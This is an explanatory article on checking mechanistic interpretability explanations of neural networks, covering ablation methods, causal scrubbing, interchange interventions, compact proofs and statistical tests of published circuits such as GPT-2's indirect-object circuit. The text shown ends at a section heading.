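# Checkable certificates for mechanistic interpretability claims

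## What it means to check an explanation of a neural network

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and an automatic training process sets its adjustable numbers, called weights. The developers design that process but usually do not know what procedure the trained network follows. Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to recover that procedure. Its researchers produce mechanistic explanations, which are claims about which internal parts compute what, and how the parts combine to produce a behaviour.

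Anyone who wants to rely on someone else's explanation of a neural network has to judge whether it is right. According to *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, this usually means understanding both the explanation and the network in depth and then applying one's own judgement, which does not scale to larger models or larger teams. The alternative would be a certificate, meaning material that accompanies a claim and lets someone else confirm it by a fixed procedure. Can an explanation of a neural network come with a certificate that takes less work to check than to produce?

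### The network as a graph

Most of the work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) breaks the layers into two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from the vector at one token to the vector at another. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer then transforms the vector at each position separately. Each component adds its output to a running sum, called the residual stream, and every later component takes its input only from that sum. At the end, the network turns the sum into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

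One can draw a neural network as a graph, with a node for each attention head or MLP layer and an edge wherever one's output feeds into another. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) treat this as a causal graph. They measure a component's effect on a given input as the difference between the network's output when the component has its natural value (its activation) and the output when that value is replaced with a substitute.

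A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that someone claims carries out a particular task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example, in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences of this pattern, it gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. According to the paper, some heads detect which name occurs twice, others use this to steer attention away from that name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. The circuit has 26 heads, including backups and helpers.

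The negative half of the claim, that the other 118 heads do not matter for this task, is easier to test. It does not cover the MLP layers. Wang and colleagues left those running throughout, and found that the model could not do the task if they knocked out every MLP layer after the first.

### Switching parts off

An ablation replaces part of a network's internal activity with other values to test whether the behaviour changes. Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside their circuit and measured the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names. The gap averaged 3.56 in the full network and 0.46 less in the circuit alone, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. This measures faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation, run in place of the network or imposed on it, reproduces what the network does.

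"Switching off" a head can mean several things, because something has to replace its output. Suppose a component outputs 9, 10 or 11 depending on the input. Zero ablation replaces the output with 0, a value the component never produces. Mean ablation replaces it with the average, 10. Resampling ablation replaces it with the component's output on another input, so 9, 10 or 11. Now suppose a component outputs only −5 or +5, with a mean of 0. Mean ablation then also supplies a value that never occurs, and only resampling uses values the component produces. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that mean ablation averages the activations, whereas resampling averages the effects of many different replacements, and these are quite different quantities in a network full of non-linear steps.

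Wang and colleagues tried zero ablation and got noisy results. They suspected that later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant offset, which zeroing also removes. They settled on mean ablation, averaging over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which removes information about who did what but keeps the grammar. Researchers have not since settled on one method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses zero ablation for its main experiments, though it acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value and repeats them with mean ablation as a check.

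Redwood Research argues for testing the claim that a component doesn't matter by resampling, which replaces the component's output with its output on a random other input. The claim usually means that the output carries no information relevant to the task. Hardly anyone means that the output is unused, which would imply that even replacing it with enormous numbers does no harm. Resampling keeps the output typical of the component and breaks only its connection to the current input, so if the usual claim is true, the swap should do no damage.

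Li and Janson (2024) object in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that a swap not only deletes information but can also "spoof" the rest of the network by inserting false information. If the replacement comes from a sentence about Gary, later components receive the wrong name, which is worse than receiving none. They propose replacing a component's output with the constant that hurts performance least. Any extra loss under another method whose replacement doesn't depend on the current input must then come from spoofing. On the task with the two names, for the median component, the loss under the best constant was 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resampling and 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation. On this evidence, most of the importance that the common methods assign to a component is harm done by misleading values. This counts against using resampling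 to measure importance, but it matters less when the claim is that a component is irrelevant, since giving an irrelevant component the wrong name should not affect the output.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested the same GPT-2 circuit and showed how much the choice of method can change the result. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole nodes. Ablating edges instead raised the score, in one version to a median well over 100%, which means that the circuit alone separated the names more sharply than the full network did. Using resampled activations instead of averages lowered the score. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave a substantially higher figure than averaging first.

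One example shows that this is more than measurement noise. It uses a tiny transformer that a program called Tracr compiled from known source code, so the true mechanism is not in doubt. At each position in a text, the model outputs the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. The only useful information one of its edges carries is the position of each token. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the edge is included in the circuit. Resampling leaves the edge out, because swapping in its value from another input preserves the position information and changes nothing the model uses. Both circuits are correct under different definitions of the task, since only zero ablation counts working out the position as part of it. A faithfulness score therefore holds only relative to an intervention distribution, the stated rule for drawing the replacement values.

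### From a plausible story to a checkable claim

Many explanations are never put through even a test of this sort. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, acknowledges that the field has commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions. One popular method is to collect the inputs that a component responds to most strongly and look for what they have in common. The review cites an experiment on BERT, an older Google language model, in which human annotators gave the same internal direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from, though real examples supported each reading. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) relays a similar complaint that attention heatmaps help researchers build intuitions but often do not amount to a claim that a test could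 refute.

To be checkable, a claim has to state a behaviour, a set of inputs, a prediction, and a measure of failure. The claim about the GPT-2 circuit comes close to stating all four. The behaviour is scoring the right name above the other one, and the inputs are sentences from fifteen templates with random names, places and objects. The prediction is that mean-ablating every head outside the circuit will leave the gap between the names' scores roughly as it was. The measure of failure is how much the gap shrinks. But this measure has no threshold, so it doesn't settle whether a 13% loss refutes the claim.

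The set of inputs matters as much as the score. Wang and colleagues wrote sentences in which both names occur twice, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, but these sentences don't fit the fifteen templates, so the claim doesn't cover them. Within the templates, Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness varied widely from one sentence to the next. The circuit matches the network on average but not on many individual sentences, so the same data would support a claim about the average and refute a claim about every sentence.

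### Producing and checking

Some claims are hard to establish but easy to confirm. For example, finding two smaller whole numbers whose product is 8051 takes some time by hand, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8051 takes seconds. For well-chosen numbers of many hundreds of digits, no publicly known method on ordinary computers would find the factors in a human lifetime. The party that finds the factors is the producer, the party that multiplies them is the checker, and the pair of factors is the certificate. The checker doesn't need to know how the producer found the pair or whether the producer is honest.

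A checking procedure with that last property is called sound, meaning that it never accepts a false claim, whatever the producer supplies. For example, 8053 is prime, so if a producer claims that it is the product of two smaller whole numbers, the checker can multiply any pair the producer submits and find that the result is not 8053.

The usual ablation tests are far from sound. Wang and colleagues suspected hidden redundancy in GPT-2 because removing the heads that copy the name lowered the score by only 5%, as backup heads took over. In addition to faithfulness, they therefore required that the circuit and the full network behave alike when any subset of the circuit's heads is removed from both. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so they could test only a sample. Removing random subsets, or whole groups of heads with a shared function, revealed no problem, and a checker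 who stopped there would have accepted the circuit as complete. But a search aimed at finding bad subsets found discrepancies as large as 3.09, on a scale where the full network scores 3.56.

For neural networks the certified claim is usually a bound. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, state theorems of the form

E[ f(l, M(t)) ] ≥ b,

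where M is the network, t an input, l the correct label, f a score such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and E the average over a stated distribution of inputs. A program reads the weights and computes b. A separate mathematical argument shows that, for any weights whatever, the program's output never exceeds the true average, and this is what makes the procedure sound. Gross and colleagues build what they know of the mechanism into the program. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the same scheme as a verifier that takes two inputs, the weights and the explanation, and returns a worst-case bound. If the verifier is sound, a wrong explanation can cost the producer a good bound but cannot buy a false one.

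Soundness alone is easy to achieve, and two trivial strategies do it. The first is to run the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy without any explanation. This is feasible for a toy network that reads four numbers between 0 and 63, since there are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. It is infeasible for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-2's, which allows more than 10⁷⁰ texts of fifteen tokens. The second is to claim only that accuracy is at least 0%, which is true of any network and requires no computation. Such a guarantee is called a vacuous bound. Gross and colleagues therefore judge a proof by the amount of computation needed to check it and the ratio of the bound to the true accuracy. An explanation is useful if it helps prove a bound close to the true accuracy with much less computation than running every input.

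### Tests, statistics and proofs

Researchers have built three kinds of artifact for checking explanations, and each requires the checker to trust different things. The weakest is a test that anyone can rerun. The producer publishes the explanation, the inputs and the rule for replacing activations, and the checker runs the same code and compares scores. One example is causal scrubbing, Redwood Research's method of swapping activations that an explanation treats as interchangeable. Rerunning the test catches mistakes and invented results, but it gives no guarantee about inputs or swaps that the test did not try.

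A statistic is more useful when it comes with an error rate, which measures how likely the procedure is to mislead. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies this approach to six circuits from the research literature. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,500 random inputs are enough to estimate a network's accuracy to within one percentage point, with at most a 5% chance of a larger error, whether there are 16.8 million possible inputs or 10⁷⁰. The checker is not strictly sound, because it has a small, known chance of accepting a false claim. It also has to control the sampling, since a producer could choose easy inputs.

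A worst-case proof removes both the chance of error and the dependence on a sample. Gross and colleagues produced such proofs for small transformers that find the largest number in a list. The proofs must account for everything the explanation leaves out, so Gross and colleagues assumed that the unexplained parts take whatever values hurt performance most, a method they call pessimal ablation. These assumptions compound in a network with many unexplained parts, and the proven bound on performance can become vacuous even when the network performs almost perfectly.

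A certificate that a network performs well does not by itself certify an explanation of its mechanism, because one can measure accuracy without an explanation, either by sampling inputs or by brute force, running the network on every input. A proof of a bound on accuracy supports an explanation when using the explanation makes the proof much shorter than brute force, and the bound becomes much weaker without it.

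## Causal scrubbing: swapping activations that an explanation calls interchangeable

Ablating every attention head outside a circuit tests whether those heads matter, but not what the heads inside the circuit do. Wang and colleagues claimed that certain heads in GPT-2 detect which name occurs twice. If those heads did something else useful, the circuit would still have kept 87% of the performance. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research published in 2022, tests claims about which components matter and what they do. The idea is that if a component's output conveys only one fact about the input, its output on any other input that shares this fact should work just as well in its place.

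### An explanation as two graphs and a map

A hypothesis in causal scrubbing consists of two graphs and a map between them. The graph G represents the network's computation, and the interpretation graph I represents the simpler computation that the explanation attributes to the network. The map c assigns each node of I to a node of G, and G must have an edge corresponding to each edge of I. If c leaves out a node of G, the hypothesis implies that this node doesn't matter for the behaviour.

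Redwood Research illustrates this with a toy network that reads three numbers, z1, z2 and z3, and answers true or false. In G, the nodes A, B and C each read all three numbers, and node D combines their outputs into the answer. Under the hypothesis, A checks whether z1 is greater than 3, B checks whether z2 is greater than 3, and D checks whether at least one of these is true, while C and z3 don't matter.

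Causal scrubbing tests the claim that A's activations are interchangeable among all inputs with z1 above 3, and separately among all other inputs. This claim is weaker than one about which activation of A stands for "true". Nobody has to work that out, because the map doesn't state how a node encodes its value.

Researchers may rewrite G in a more convenient form, provided the new form gives the same result on every input in the dataset. For example, to test a formula for a component's output, they can split the output into the formula's prediction plus an error, and claim that the error doesn't matter. If the formula is poor, the error contains useful information, and swapping it hurts the model's performance.

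### Swapping from the output backwards

In an ordinary run, A, B and C all receive the same input. Causal scrubbing has to give them different inputs, so it treats the network as a tree in which every path from input to output starts from its own copy of the input. A node that feeds two later nodes appears in the tree twice. Replacing an activation then means changing the copies of the input that feed into it.

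The algorithm starts at the output and works back. For the toy network, one pass could go like this:

1. Draw a random reference input, say (5, 6, 7), and keep its correct label, "true", for scoring.
2. Under the interpretation, D is true on this input. Draw another input on which D is true, say (2, 9, 4).
3. On the new input, A should be false and B true. For A, draw an input with z1 of 3 or less, say (1, 8, 0). For B, draw one with z2 above 3, say (0, 5, 6). For C, draw any input at all, say (7, 7, 2).
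4. A should depend only on z1, so keep the 1 and take the other two numbers from a further random input, which might give (1, 4, 9). Do the same for B, keeping the 5, which might give (6, 5, 8).
5. Run A on (1, 4, 9), B on (6, 5, 8) and C on (7, 7, 2), pass the three activations to D, and score its answer against the label from step 1.

The output now depends on pieces of five inputs, and the reference input contributes only its label. If the hypothesis is right, D should still output "true". The algorithm repeats this for many reference inputs and averages the scores.

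Redwood Research describes the hypothesis as a blacklist that rules out some swaps and permits the rest. The algorithm makes as many of the permitted swaps as it can in a single run. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proved a precise version of this in a draft from the same year, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. They showed that the algorithm's way of choosing inputs for the tree is the most random (it has the highest entropy) of all those that give each node of the interpretation the same mix of incoming values as ordinary data would.

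The hypothesis and the dataset determine almost all of the intervention distribution, which helps a checker because the producer can't pick a convenient one. The remaining choice is whether the irrelevant inputs to a node come from one random example or several. By default they share one, since the result would otherwise depend on whether an attention layer was drawn as a single node or as one node per head. A producer can change this default by rewriting the graphs, so the checker needs the graphs themselves and not just a description of the idea behind them.

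### The score and its two baselines

The behaviour to explain is usually that the network achieves a low loss, a penalty for wrong predictions averaged over the dataset. The score compares three losses:

loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_network) × 100%.

L_network is the loss of the untouched network, and a hypothesis that preserves this loss scores 100%. L_shuffled is the loss after pairing the network's outputs with the labels of other inputs, and a hypothesis that produces this loss scores 0%. One such hypothesis is that the network's output is unrelated to its input, which someone could propose without knowing how the network works. The score can also fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Chan and colleagues caution that it isn't very meaningful as a fraction and is mainly useful for comparing hypotheses.

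The shuffled baseline is easy to beat, which affects how one should read the first results. A network that is confident and usually right becomes confident and often wrong once the labels no longer match, and does much worse than a cautious guess that ignores the input.

### Balanced brackets

The first study used a small transformer that classifies a string of parentheses as balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like "())(". Redwood Research had already taken this network apart with informal methods, and it used causal scrubbing to test three claims from that work:

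- Claim 1 concerns the three attention heads that pass important information directly to the output. Two of them check that the string has equally many opening and closing parentheses and starts with an opening one. The remaining head checks that the nesting depth never goes negative.
- Claim 2 traces how the first two heads get their information. An earlier head calculates the proportion of opening parentheses, and the embedding at the first position shows whether the string starts with one.
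- Claim 3 describes how the depth-checking head uses its input at each position, reading from right to left.

Claims 1 and 2 together recovered 88% of the loss, claims 1 and 3 recovered 84%, and all three recovered 72%. More specific claims permit more swaps, often several layers deep, so a lower recovery is unsurprising. Testing the full hypothesis combined up to 51 inputs in one run. Redwood Research concluded that the hypothesis was subtly wrong because it either missed some pathways or misidentified some features.

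These percentages look better than they are. The untouched classifier had a loss of 0.0003, and the scrubbed one that scored 72% had a loss of 1.22, which implies a loss of about 4.4 for the shuffled baseline. About 26% of the strings in the dataset were balanced. A classifier that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.573 and so score about 87%, higher than two of the three hypotheses. The researchers still considered the 72% meaningful, because the scrubbed network gives very confident answers and each mistake adds a lot to its loss. They expected that rescaling its output would bring its loss well below that of the constant guess. Still, a checker needs to know the underlying losses to interpret a percentage.

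### Induction in a two-layer language model

The second study tested a well-known claim about how language models predict repeated text. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again, "Curie" is a good guess for the next word. Researchers call this kind of prediction induction and attribute it to particular attention heads, called induction heads. An attention head compares a query, computed at the current token, with a key computed at each earlier token, and it copies information (the value) from the tokens whose keys match the query.

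Redwood Research studied an induction head in the second layer of a language model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. In the simplest account, the head's query and value come directly from the token embeddings, so they encode only which token is present. The key comes from first-layer attention to the previous token. The key at "Curie" therefore encodes that "Marie" came before it, the query at the second "Marie" matches this key, and the head copies "Curie".

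The test used passages of web text ending in a token after which induction often helps, but it scored the model on the actual next token. The researchers wanted to explain what determines when the model uses induction, as well as how it performs induction. The simple account recovered only 35% of the loss.

They then made three changes:

- They let the head compare groups of three consecutive tokens instead of single tokens.
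- They let the query and the value also depend on what the first layer computes from the current position.
- They added a special case for three first-layer heads that attend to earlier occurrences of the current token. For these heads, they treated as important only what the output would be if each token attended just to itself.

The revised hypothesis recovered 86%. The original hypothesis's 35% is more informative because it shows that a widely accepted explanation left out much of what the head does. The 86% is weaker evidence because the hypothesis was revised in response to the scores, so a checker would want to repeat the test on text not used for the revisions.

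### What the low scores led to

A few months later, one of the researchers commented on the Redwood Research post that he had been wrong to think he knew what the scores meant. He would have been sympathetic to calling an explanation basically correct if it had scored 95%, but he couldn't tell from the actual scores whether the explanations had minor gaps or were too incomplete to be useful. He suggested judging an explanation by what one can do with it, such as constructing inputs that fool the network.

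In a later review, Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, still thought the score was the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour someone had explained. But he doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy, and he said causal scrubbing had led Redwood Research to give up interpretability within months. He thought few others had adopted the method because it is annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad. Someone who replied to the review partly disagreed. They had built a version of the test and found that a published explanation of how small networks do modular arithmetic held up quite well, and others had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to interpretability puzzles.

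### Interchange interventions

Another group of researchers arrived at a similar test from the theory of causal models. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, present a general version of the theory and treat causal scrubbing as one of the methods it covers. The theory asks when a simple causal model H is a faithful summary of a detailed one L, such as a neural network. Suppose that τ translates the internal state of L into values for the variables of H. Then for every input x and every intervention i on L, the requirement is

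τ(L_i(x)) = H_τ(i)(x).

Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same values as translating the change first and then applying it to the summary.

Researchers rarely know τ for a neural network. An interchange intervention doesn't need τ because it takes the new values from a second input. In the toy example, suppose we run the network on (1, 2, 7), where both checks are false and the answer is "false". We then replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), where z1 is above 3. The same replacement in the explanation makes A's check true and changes the answer to "true", so the network's answer should change too. The usual score is the share of random interchanges after which the network and the explanation give the same output.

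Causal scrubbing would never make this swap, because it changes A's value in the explanation. Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the behaviour unchanged, whereas interchange interventions also test predictions about how the behaviour should change. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) shows that each test accepts some explanations that the other rejects.

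Causal scrubbing gives a perfect score to an explanation in which every node passes along the entire input. Under that explanation, no two different inputs count as equivalent at any node, so causal scrubbing can't swap anything. Interchange interventions can show that the explanation is false. If a node really held the entire input, replacing its activation with one from another input should produce the other input's answer, and in most networks it won't.

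Causal scrubbing is also stricter because its tree can feed a node combinations of inputs that swaps on the ordinary graph can't produce. Jenner and colleagues give an example of a four-node network where ordinary swaps can mix at most two inputs in the output, while the tree can mix three. An explanation may pass every ordinary swap and fail only on such a mixture. However, causal scrubbing can take more computation, since the tree can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation, while the computation for a single interchange grows only in proportion to that size.

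Both tests measure only the final output, so an explanation can include an invented mechanism as long as it never affects the answer. For the same reason, a perfect interchange score doesn't establish the equation above, which also covers the intermediate variables. Neither test finds the explanation. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that researchers have to choose which matches between network and explanation to test, and may miss the real structure if they choose badly.

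### Why a pass does not confirm an explanation

Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on small artificial graphs with known mechanisms. One graph added four digits in the order ((x0 + x1) + x2) + x3. They tested 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order of the digits. The correct order had a scrubbed loss of 0, as did the order with the first two digits swapped, which leaves every intermediate sum unchanged. The other orders had higher losses, which roughly increased with the number of intermediate sums they got wrong.

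Causal scrubbing, like the usual ablation tests, is not sound, because a false hypothesis can pass it. A Redwood researcher, replying to the critique, recommended thinking of it as a way to compute a bold prediction from a hypothesis. A failed prediction shows that something in the hypothesis is wrong, but a successful one doesn't show that the hypothesis is true, since false hypotheses can lead to true predictions. He regretted that the original post had called the method a test of hypotheses.

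Redwood Research described several ways for a false hypothesis to pass. If two features always occur together in the dataset, no swap can reveal which of them a component detects. If no other input in the dataset has the property that a component supposedly detects, there is nothing to swap in. Networks also contain parts that suppress a useful behavior in cases where it would cause errors, and on a dataset without such cases these parts only lower performance. An explanation can then omit them and still seem to account for all of the performance.

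In practice, refutation is less clear-cut than the logic suggests. The algorithm permits a swap only when two inputs have exactly the same value in the interpretation, yet its users accept hypotheses that recover 86% of the loss. Redwood Research acknowledged this inconsistency. By a strict standard, a score clearly below 100% refutes the hypothesis, and all five scores from the two studies were clearly below 100%.

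### Errors that cancel

The critique's main finding was that scrubbing can lower a network's error on some inputs and raise it on others, leaving the average unchanged. In one example, the network should add up a list of numbers, the last of which is either +1 or −1. It computes the correct sum but then adds 2, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the network ignores the last number.

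Under this hypothesis, the algorithm replaces the last number with one from another input chosen at random. Half the time the number stays the same, and so does the error. A quarter of the time −1 replaces +1, which lowers the sum by 2 and brings the error to 0. In the remaining quarter +1 replaces −1, and the error grows to 4. The average error is still 2. With random labels the error is 6, so the false hypothesis recovers (6 − 2)/(6 − 2), or 100%. This can happen only because the network makes mistakes that a swap can correct. Scheurer and colleagues advise particular caution with networks that do poorly on the task.

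Comparing the losses input by input reveals the problem. The loss changes by 2 on half of the inputs, so the average size of the change is 1 instead of 0. Scheurer and colleagues recommended looking at individual inputs, and Redwood researchers told them that Redwood had begun to do so.

Yet Chan and colleagues defend the use of averages. They argue that an explanation required to match the full range of a network's outputs would also have to explain any random noise in them, and would even have to explain a network with random weights that does nothing interesting. A commenter on the *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* post objected that something with no net effect on one dataset may matter a great deal on another, so an explanation that leaves it out is incomplete. An average is enough for someone who wants to know why the network does well on this dataset, but not for someone who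 wants to predict what it will do on new inputs.

### Same outputs, different mechanism

Causal scrubbing can give two different procedures the same score if they always produce the same result. Scheurer and colleagues built a graph that checks whether 1/x0 is less than 1/x1, and tested the hypothesis that it checks whether x0 is greater than x1. The two checks are equivalent on the digits 1 to 9, and the hypothesis had a loss of 0 even though the graph never compares x0 and x1 directly.

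A reply to the critique pointed out that this hypothesis is true but limited. Its single node specifies only what that part of the network computes, not how. Similarly, an explanation with one node for "sorts the list" leaves the sorting method unspecified. If the explanation spells out the steps of one method, causal scrubbing can reject it when the network uses another. A checker therefore has to consider both the score and how finely the interpretation divides the network.

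The equivalence may also hold only on the test data. The two formulas disagree on the inputs −1 and 2, since −1 is less than 1/2 but not greater than 2. A hypothesis that passes on positive numbers may still fail on negative ones.

### A component that matters once in 10,000 inputs

Averages can also hide rare behaviour. Suppose a network answers yes or no, and an explanation correctly describes all of it except one component, which flips the answer on 1 input in 10,000. The explanation treats this component as irrelevant, so causal scrubbing replaces its activation with its activation on another, randomly chosen input.

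On the rare input that should trigger a flip, the replacement almost always comes from an ordinary input, so the flip disappears. This changes about 1 answer in 10,000. On an ordinary input, the replacement has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming from a trigger input and adding a flip, which changes about 1 more answer in 10,000. With p = 1/10,000, the total share of changed answers is 2p(1 − p), or just under 2 in 10,000, so the scrubbed network agrees with the original on about 99.98% of inputs.

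Published explanations recover 72% or 86% of the loss, so hardly anyone would question a score of 99.98%. Yet a test on 1,000 random inputs has an 82% chance of finding no changed answers, and a checker would need about 15,000 inputs for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Comparing input by input exposed the cancelling errors, but it doesn't help if the sample contains no changed answer. A confidence interval would show how precisely the test had measured the score, but not whether the missing 0.02% is harmless.

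Redwood Research hoped that improved versions of causal scrubbing could help judge whether a network will misbehave in cases too rare for random sampling to find. The original version uses random sampling, so it would miss those cases too.

Redwood Research had proposed letting an adversary make a hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the score most. In the discussion of the critique, Shlegeris suggested choosing the permitted set of swaps that makes the hypothesis look worst, which he took to be equivalent. Another commenter proposed using the single worst replacement for every input. In the example, the component would always receive its activation from a trigger input, so the answer would flip on every ordinary input and agreement would fall from 99.98% to 0.01%. The search can succeed only if the dataset contains a trigger input, whereas pessimal ablation doesn't need one because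 it assumes the most harmful values from the start.

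## Hypothesis tests applied to six published circuits

Causal scrubbing produces a score but sets no threshold for passing, so two people can disagree about whether an explanation that scores 86% passed. A statistical hypothesis test has a threshold set in advance. The researcher states a null hypothesis, a precise claim that experiments can count against, and chooses how often to risk rejecting it when it is true, usually 5% of the time. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turned the claim "this circuit does the task" into five such tests and used ablation to run them on six published circuits.

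### The six circuits

The most studied of the six circuits is the one in GPT-2 small that completes the sentence about Mary and John. Its task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because the correct name, Mary, is the sentence's indirect object.

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output. They replaced a head's direct contribution to a later component with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and checked whether the gap between the two names' scores shrank. This led them first to the three heads that copy the name, which they call "name movers". When they passed a name straight through one of these heads, it came out among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The four heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name mainly pass on its position in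 the sentence rather than the name itself, and they get that position from earlier heads that detect the repetition. Two more heads lower the right name's score, and Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the model's loss when it is wrong.

Three other circuits also come from trained models:

- The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, continues "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.
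- The docstring circuit, in a four-layer model, predicts which parameter comes next in the documentation of a Python function.
- The induction circuit, in a two-layer model, completes "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

The last two circuits come from Tracr models, whose true mechanisms are known. One model reverses a sequence, and the other tracks the share of x's in a text. Both circuits should pass a good test, so they also serve as a check on the tests.

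Shi and colleagues treat a circuit as a set of edges and run it by replacing the activations on all other edges. They use zeros for the induction circuit and, for the other three trained circuits, activations from a matching prompt that lacks the crucial information. For example, if the prompt asks for a year later than 1973, changing 1973 to 1901 makes almost any two-digit ending correct.

### Three tests for an ideal circuit

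An ideal circuit would do the task as well as the full model, contain everything the model uses for the task, and contain nothing else. Each of these properties has its own test.

The equivalence test compares the circuit's score with the model's on each input. If the circuit is as good as the model, each should outperform the other about half the time. Writing Δ for the circuit's score minus the model's, the null hypothesis is

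|P(Δ > 0) − 1/2| < 0.1,

so a circuit is good enough if its true win rate is between 40% and 60%. All four circuits from trained models did much worse. The IOI circuit came closest, beating the model on 24% of inputs.

This test counts how often a circuit outperforms the model but ignores by how much. A circuit that is slightly worse than the model on every input fails, while one that is far better on half the inputs and far worse on the other half passes. Ties also don't count as wins, so the formula would reject the Tracr circuits, which always score exactly the same as their models. Shi and colleagues counted these circuits as passing without applying the test, because their performance is identical to the models' by design.

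For the independence test, the researchers remove the circuit and run the rest of the model. The null hypothesis is that the remainder's score on an input is unrelated to the full model's score on it, as it should be if the circuit contained everything the model uses. The researchers measure dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is near zero for unrelated quantities and can detect nonlinear relationships. They shuffle the model's scores among the inputs many times to break any relationship, and recalculate HSIC after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a higher HSIC than the real data, so a small p-value is evidence that the remainder still carries information about the task. Among the trained circuits, only induction passed.

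The minimality test checks for unnecessary edges. The researchers remove one edge at a time and measure the average change in the circuit's score. Removing even a useless edge may change the score a little. To estimate how much, they "inflate" the circuit by adding a random path from input to output, then remove one of the new edges and record the change. They did this 10,000 times each for IOI and greater-than and 1,000 times for the other circuits. The comparison assumes the random paths are useless. For each original edge, the null hypothesis is that removing it changes the score more than removing a random added edge would, at least 90% of the time.

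Rejecting this null hypothesis for even one edge means the circuit isn't minimal. Testing many edges makes a false alarm more likely, so Shi and colleagues apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of edges. In a circuit with 100 edges, an edge counts as unnecessary only if its p-value is below 0.0005.

The IOI and greater-than circuits still failed. Removing about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit, or about half of those in the greater-than circuit, hardly changed faithfulness. This seems to conflict with the original IOI study by Wang and colleagues, which found that every head in the circuit matters, but that study tested heads instead of edges. For each head, it looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make that head matter, and it accepted effects as small as 1% of the full model's score.

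| Circuit | Equivalence (share of wins) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, both | Pass (always tied) | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass (0.669) | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail (0.01) | Pass |
| IOI | Fail (24%) | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail (0.000) | Fail |

The docstring circuit's pass on the minimality test is doubtful. The paper's main text counts the circuit as minimal, but an appendix lists it among the failures and reports that fewer than half of its edges differed significantly from the random ones. Even a clear pass means only that the test found no edge that had as little effect as a random one. Other researchers have since produced circuits that are provably minimal.

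### Passing by default

All three null hypotheses describe an ideal circuit, so a circuit passes when the test fails to reject the null. (The caption of the paper's results table contradicts the text by giving a tick the opposite meaning.) The 5% significance level therefore limits the risk of failing an ideal circuit. The tests don't limit the risk of accepting a bad circuit, which is the greater concern for a checker. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study this second risk for the equivalence and independence tests.

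Smaller samples make the tests easier to pass. Under the equivalence test's formula, a circuit that loses to the model on all six of six inputs has a p-value of 0.051, so it passes. A circuit can pass with only two wins on ten inputs, but clearly fails with 24 wins on 100. A producer who controls the sample size can therefore get a pass by testing on fewer inputs. Sample size may also affect how to interpret the induction circuit's pass on the independence test, since the dataset for that task has only 40 passages of text.

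Trials of generic drugs avoid this problem by reversing the null hypothesis, so that the generic is presumed to differ from the original by more than a set margin until the data show otherwise. A reversed equivalence test would need about 75 inputs to pass even a circuit that won exactly half of them. Another remedy is to report an interval, which stays wide while data are scarce. Researchers have since certified IOI circuits with confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid however often one looks at the results.

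### Comparisons with random circuits

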